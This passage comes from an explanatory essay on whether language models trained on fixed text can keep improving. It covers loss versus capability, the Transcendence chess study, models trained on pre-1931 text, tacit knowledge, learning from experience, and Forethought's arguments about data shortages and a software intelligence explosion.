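They do not show that anyone could have reached 0.73 with GPT-4's training text. A direct test would train a model on that text using 2026 methods and computation, then measure its loss on the same held-out code. Kaplan's emphasis on algorithms is encouraging for a system with a fixed corpus, which could still adopt better algorithms. However, in the small-scale comparison of recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025, better text contributed more than better model design. Anthropic also spends computation on synthetic data, so some of its progress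 may have come from changes to its training data.

### Similar loss, different ability

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to basing such a limit on it. A developer could raise its model's measured loss at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the last part of pretraining adjusts the model, without weakening the finished product. A limit might also lead developers to use heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous.

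Kaplan's other objection bears directly on rereading. Loss is a measure of the base model, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. These are the losses on OpenAI's code and the scores on Anthropic's capability scale:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but were 22 points apart in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's public version of the scale, where o3 scores 147, the best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year, so 22 points equals roughly 16 months of progress. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was 12 points less capable. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet also had the same loss but scored 130 and 140.5.

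Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability began to rise faster when reasoning models appeared. More reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. The fourth measure, based on a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, did not speed up. Developers had probably done little reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind, so the gains may be uneven across tasks.

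In a late-2026 comment in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both accelerations. Many people attribute Anthropic's to AI agents that help with research, but agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's.

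The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own showed a matching break. Techkoll reports a possible explanation that METR researchers gave in a note, which had less review than METR's full reports. They suggest that models differ in how effectively they use additional output, such as written reasoning, and that the share of OpenAI's progress that came from this skill rather than from lower loss has changed over time. The same mismatch would appear if the test resembled newer training text and this distorted the loss record.

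Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), tried to measure how fast ability grows when loss does not change. The data covered 19 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text published after all the models' training data ended, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

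capability score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The constant *c*, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was estimated at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so models with the same loss improved 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The choice of text for measuring loss made little difference.

The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, so loss and date together predict them well. But 19 models are a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The constant *c* includes everything other than loss that improved over those 18 months, including new problem sets, better verifiers and more computation per answer. Some of these bring in outside information, so the gain at fixed loss is not a gain from a fixed body of text.

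### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

Much of the uncertainty that keeps loss above zero is harmless. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "sum". If both names are equally common, even an ideal predictor has a loss of 0.69 on that token, but the program works with either name. A model can also be capable without a low loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be highly capable.

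Tasks with many steps magnify small improvements, as in the 20-step proof. Suppose a task needs 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the model makes mistakes independently with probability *e* at each step. It completes the task with probability (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰. Suppose also that each step takes 50 tokens, and that the step is right only if the model chooses the right token at one critical position, whatever the other 49 are. If *e* falls from 2% to 1%, the probability of the right token rises from 0.98 to 0.99. The loss on that token falls by about 0.01, and the average loss over all 50 tokens falls by 0.0002.

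| Mistakes per step | Fall in average loss | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | | 13% | 34 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 0.0003 | 61% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 90% | 693 |

In this example, lowering the average loss by 0.0002 almost triples the success rate, though a change that small is far too small to see in OpenAI's record. Removing every mistake would lower the average loss by only 0.0004 in total. Yet the length of task that the model can complete half the time is about 0.69/*e*, which grows without limit as the error rate *e* approaches zero.

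By the same arithmetic, a lower loss can bring little benefit. A model that gets better at guessing variable names may reduce its loss by 0.05 without completing any more tasks. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards success on the whole task, so it concentrates on the few tokens that decide the outcome.

Task length again has a ceiling if the error rate per step cannot fall below some level, and a fixed corpus could set such a level. Suppose one in 1,000 of its facts is wrong and each step of a task relies on a different fact. A system that learned everything in the corpus and made no mistakes of its own would have only even odds of completing a 693-step task. To do better, it would have to find some of the errors, for example by noticing that two entries contradict each other or that a calculation gives an impossible result.

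## Whether a system trained on human text can go beyond its authors

A system that finds a mistake shared by all its sources has discovered something their authors did not know. Researchers disagree about how much further it could go. Training a model to predict human writing does not necessarily limit it to the ability of the best human writer.

### Whether prediction has a human ceiling

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone who lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model predicting the list in order has to factor each product. Hash functions, which scramble a text into a short code, are a harder case. It is easy to produce a page of codes, each followed by its original text, but predicting the texts would require reversing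 the function, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a good hash function.

Ordinary writing can be harder to predict than to produce. Scientists copy the numbers in a results section from their instruments, and reporters write down what happened that day, without having to foresee any of it. People may also spend days on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. A model can therefore keep lowering its loss by developing abilities beyond those of the authors.

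Commenters on the essay objected that the difficulty of a task doesn't show how well any particular system will do it. Calculating digits of π isn't limited to what humans can do either, but we can't infer from this how many digits a given machine will reach. Training also provides little signal for improvement when the factors to be predicted are very large primes, because a half-learned factoring method may predict them no better than guessing.

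Critics of the idea that prediction alone leads to superhuman ability also object that training brings a model closer to the distribution of text on the web, which includes people's mistakes and admissions of ignorance. If a page begins "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", the likely continuation is that nobody has found one. Even a model that had worked out a cure would have to predict that continuation to keep its loss low.

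Both arguments can be tested on a single number. Suppose a paper reports the melting point of a new alloy to the nearest degree. The table shows the average loss on that number, counted as one prediction, assuming errors follow a normal distribution.

| What the predictor knows | Typical error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer is between 800 and 2,000 °C | | 7.09 |
| A rule of thumb based on the alloy's composition | 100 °C | 6.02 |
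| A good physical theory | 10 °C | 3.72 |
| A perfect theory, leaving only the instrument's error | 2 °C | 2.11 |

The paper's author needed only a thermometer to find the melting point, so training does reward knowledge that the author may have lacked. But on a fixed corpus, a model can also reduce its loss on the melting point almost to zero by memorising it. The good theory saves about 3.3 bits per melting point compared with the rule of thumb, so if storing the theory takes 10,000 bits, it saves space only when the corpus contains more than about 3,000 melting points.

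Suppose a material melts at 1,374 °C, but most handbooks have copied a misprint and give 1,347 °C. A model that has learned the theory needed to predict melting points, but not the misprint, will answer about 1,374 °C. With more training, it learns the misprint and answers 1,347 °C, so it predicts the handbooks better but gives a worse answer. The theory may still be stored in its parameters, and a different prompt, such as the beginning of a report on a careful new measurement, might lead the model to use it.

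That prompt works because the corpus contains many accurate reports of measurements. For a question nobody has answered, there may be no kind of page that usually gives the right answer. A web page headed "Medical textbook, 2050", for example, is most likely fiction. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that training can reward superhuman knowledge, but not that a model will learn it or use it in its answers. Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers instead of likely ones if a verifier can recognise the correct ones.

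### Averaging out the authors' mistakes

Chess provides a clear example of a model outperforming everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter models on games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the written moves and results, never a board or the rules. One model learned from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

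The first two models played at a rating of around 1500 when they chose moves with almost no randomness, though one passage of the paper gives a figure nearer 1450 for the first model. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the available points. The third model did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on.

The amount of randomness depends on a setting called *temperature*. If a model gives move *i* the probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, then at temperature *τ* it plays that move with probability

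*p*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>1/*τ*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>1/*τ*</sup>

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts human players would. Lower temperatures favour the most popular move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position. The other 60% might split equally among three mistakes or all make the same one.

| Temperature | Model plays the best move, mistakes differ | Model plays the best move, mistake is shared |
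|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

Sampling at low temperature thus works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a model that reproduces the average behaviour of its sources cannot outperform the best of them. At low temperature, the model can outperform the best source if the sources' mistakes differ enough that the right move is the most common one.

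They suspect that the third model failed because its training games, which varied less in common positions than those of the weaker players, were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may play like someone rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not play like someone rated 2000 who makes extra mistakes. Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which is expected if occasional blunders decide games between weak players.

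Combining specialists can bring even larger gains. Suppose ten authors each know one of ten subjects perfectly and guess among four possible answers in the rest. Each author is right on 32.5% of questions overall. In every subject, the right answer makes up 32.5% of their combined answers and each wrong one 22.5%, so a model that always gives the most common answer is right every time. No one is an expert in every subject on the web, so a model could exceed every author in breadth without discovering anything.

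This source of improvement runs out quickly. If a new model trained on games played at a temperature of 0.1, the best move would appear in 99.7% of its examples of the first kind of position and 1.7% of its examples of the second. Repeating the process would bring almost no gain in the first case and reinforce the mistake in the second. Zhang and colleagues say their results are evidence of error removal, not of new abstract reasoning.

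### Models that know nothing after a certain year

A harder test is whether a model can discover something that none of the people who wrote its training text knew. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several groups have since built models trained only on old text.

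The results so far are modest. In September 2026, the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* described an experiment by Michael Hla, an independent researcher who trained a model on text from before 1900. Hla told it about puzzling observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and it seemed to imitate the language of old physics without understanding it. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, so even a success on gravity would have started from one of Einstein's central ideas.

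A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether models trained on such text could write programs in Python, a language that appeared 60 years later. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. They solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, and their performance improved slowly with scale. All their correct solutions were either single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places and wrote the function that decodes it. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus, but this required working out that decoding reverses encoding.

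Levine and colleagues also measured the loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise around the cut-off dates of its models. A model's loss can still be lower on some later events than on others, which gives researchers a way to measure how well the model anticipates the future.

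However, it is difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training text. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that talkie, despite filtering, contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the post-war division of Germany. A correct "discovery" by such a model could therefore come from its training text.

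Failures are hard to interpret too. Training talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly a thirtieth of Chinchilla's total, and scanning errors had damaged much of its training text. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that efficiency to about 70%. The weak results are therefore little evidence of what a much larger model could do with a clean copy of the same books.

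The choice of discovery also matters. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. A model with a 1911 cut-off could therefore check a new theory of gravity against numbers in its corpus. The structure of DNA is a less suitable test for a model with a 1930 cut-off, because Watson and Crick relied on X-ray and chemical evidence from later decades. Without that evidence, the model might guess the structure but could not confirm the guess.

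Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are structurally incapable of *abduction*, the invention of a new explanation. Deduction derives consequences from known rules, and induction finds rules in many examples. In Zahavy's view, general relativity required abduction because Einstein had very few relevant observations to generalize from and could not deduce the theory's starting assumptions from earlier ones.

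An experiment with simulated planets supports part of the argument. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on planetary systems that obey Newton's laws and found that it had learned a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. The predictor argument depends on good prediction leading to an understanding of causes, but a set of wrong laws can also predict well on familiar cases.

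"Structurally incapable" is still too strong for the evidence. In May 2026, an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan regards this as real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature. The proofs of autumn 2026 settled older and more famous questions. These are all mathematical results, which a system can check, whereas a new physical theory also has to match the world.

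Producing new ideas may be easier than recognising the good ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) links discovery to the Good–Turing estimate, which uses a sample to estimate the chance of seeing something new. If a sample contains 1,000 statements of fact and 200 of the facts occur only once, the chance that the next statement gives a new fact is roughly 200/1,000, or 20%. A model whose probabilities match its source should therefore assign noticeable probability to statements it has never read. These statements include both discoveries and fabrications, and the paper finds that the two overlap. More sampling will produce more of both unless the system can tell them apart.

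### What people leave out when they write

A corpus can lack a fact because nobody ever measured it, and the information bound then applies to any reader, however capable. Other facts are missing because people measured or learned them but did not write them down.

Some knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit, is hard to put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser, and found none that had succeeded using only published descriptions. Every successful team had been in contact with people from a laboratory that already had one. A reader who understood enough physics might work out some of this tacit knowledge from first principles, as the predictor argument suggests, but other parts may depend on quirks of particular components that no text describes.

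Authors also tend to leave out failures. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the journal record of 74 antidepressant trials with the judgments of the American regulators with whom the trials were registered. The regulators judged 38 trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive result. Someone who read only the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when 51% had. A careful reader might suspect such a bias from other evidence, but could not work out what each missing trial had found.

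Finished work often doesn't show the steps that produced it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of financial models in Excel. A corpus may contain thousands of completed spreadsheets but no record of how experts build them, such as which figures they check first and which attempts they abandon. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build such models as demonstrations. Ruan and colleagues' method of inferring the thoughts behind a text can fill some of these gaps, but it may infer the wrong steps because several processes can lead to the same spreadsheet.

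### The case for learning from experience

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that systems will have to learn mainly by acting and observing the results. They suggest that a system trained to imitate human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Moving from one way of thinking to the next took experiments. They conclude that a system trained only to imitate today's reasoning will inherit today's mistaken assumptions.

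Their examples cover two kinds of experience, which differ in whether they require new facts about the world. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, which required no new facts of this kind. An agent that adjusts someone's health plan according to their heart rate and sleep needs measurements that can't be worked out from any existing text.

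Experiments also provide evidence that observation alone does not. For example, barometers fall before storms. Someone with only a record of barometer readings and storms could not tell whether the falling needle caused the storms, but pushing the needle down by hand would soon show whether it did. A reader with a fixed corpus can learn from the experiments reported in it, but cannot choose the next one.

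Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, emphasises how much data people take in through their senses. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry around two million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in about 115 trillion bytes of raw visual data. The text corpus of Qwen3, a large language model, is of similar size, at 144 trillion bytes if each token is four bytes.

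The number of bytes in a dataset is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it, though. Visual input is nearly the same from one moment to the next, while a sentence can sum up years of observation. People born blind receive far less sensory data and reason as well as anyone else.

A model can also learn a good deal about the physical world from text alone. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places and fitted a linear formula to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal states. The formula gave good estimates for places they had not used to fit it. The models were trained only on text, but people often write about which places are near each other. Geography is an easy case, since people write much less about things like how hard to grip a wet glass.

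### Learners that need less data

If text runs out, a system might improve how it learns. Forethought argues that data shortages will slow rapid AI progress but not prevent it, because AI systems could design learning methods that need far fewer examples.

The essay distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer may need more data of the kind it has (*quantity*), better demonstrations of the same skills (*quality*), or examples of skills missing from its data (*coverage*). The essay also divides future progress into three phases. First, current methods bring AI to the level of human AI researchers. Next, AI improves its own software inside a data centre, which the essay calls a software intelligence explosion. Finally, the improved AI learns the many jobs of the wider economy.

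Forethought accepts that data shortages could significantly delay the first phase. Limited text already reduces the gains from pretraining, and there are few records of skills such as choosing a good research question. Forethought does not expect the amount of data to matter much in the second phase, because better software means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

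It predicts two other problems there. The first is a shortage of written material. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, none of that material will exist, and a few papers by the inventor will not make up for it. The second is data quality. Developers can now improve their data by filtering it or hiring experts, but once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist.

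Forethought argues that these handicaps would delay every step by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate. Suppose that without them, successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. But if the handicap doubles at every step, each takes 12 months and the acceleration disappears. The argument depends on whether good training examples become steadily harder to make. Sceptics can point out that reinforcement learning works only where something can judge the results, and judging may become harder as the work goes further beyond what people understand. Forethought replies that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it, and would be surprised if the handicaps more than doubled the length of the second phase.

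A sceptic might also ask whether a learning method developed on simulated tasks would work in the real world. Forethought answers that trained networks transfer poorly to new subjects while learning methods transfer well. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, the method that produced it, learned both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. These examples are encouraging, but many other methods did well on one set of problems and never worked elsewhere. It is hard to know how many, because failures attract less attention than successes.

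The NanoGPT Slowrun's tenfold gain within weeks, though on a small corpus, gives some support to the idea that learners can become more efficient. The gap to human learning is much larger than tenfold. A child encounters perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Qwen3's corpus contains around 27 trillion, some 270,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair, since the model learns far more facts than the child and the child also learns through other senses. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency, and puts more hope in a combination of methods, including learning from material in the prompt and from synthetic text.

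It also describes an obstacle that could stop the acceleration altogether. Some software improvements help only when developers train larger models on more data, and computing power would grow slowly during such a short period. The essay classifies this obstacle as a shortage of computing power, not data.

Like the rereading machine, a system in the second phase could learn without any new facts about the world. It could run experiments in which it trains programs on data it already has, because the results are calculations. But Forethought's AI is not limited to such experiments, since human experts contribute early in the phase and the AI can test its methods on some real tasks.

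The third phase explicitly depends on new data. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, providing more than 300 years of experience. Where only one person does a job, the AI would have to shadow that person. Companies might refuse to share such records, but Forethought expects competition to overcome their reluctance and guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year. Even if that forecast is right, it is not an example of unlimited gains from fixed text, because a very efficient learner would still need some new data, even if it might need to watch a glassblower for only an afternoon instead of a decade.
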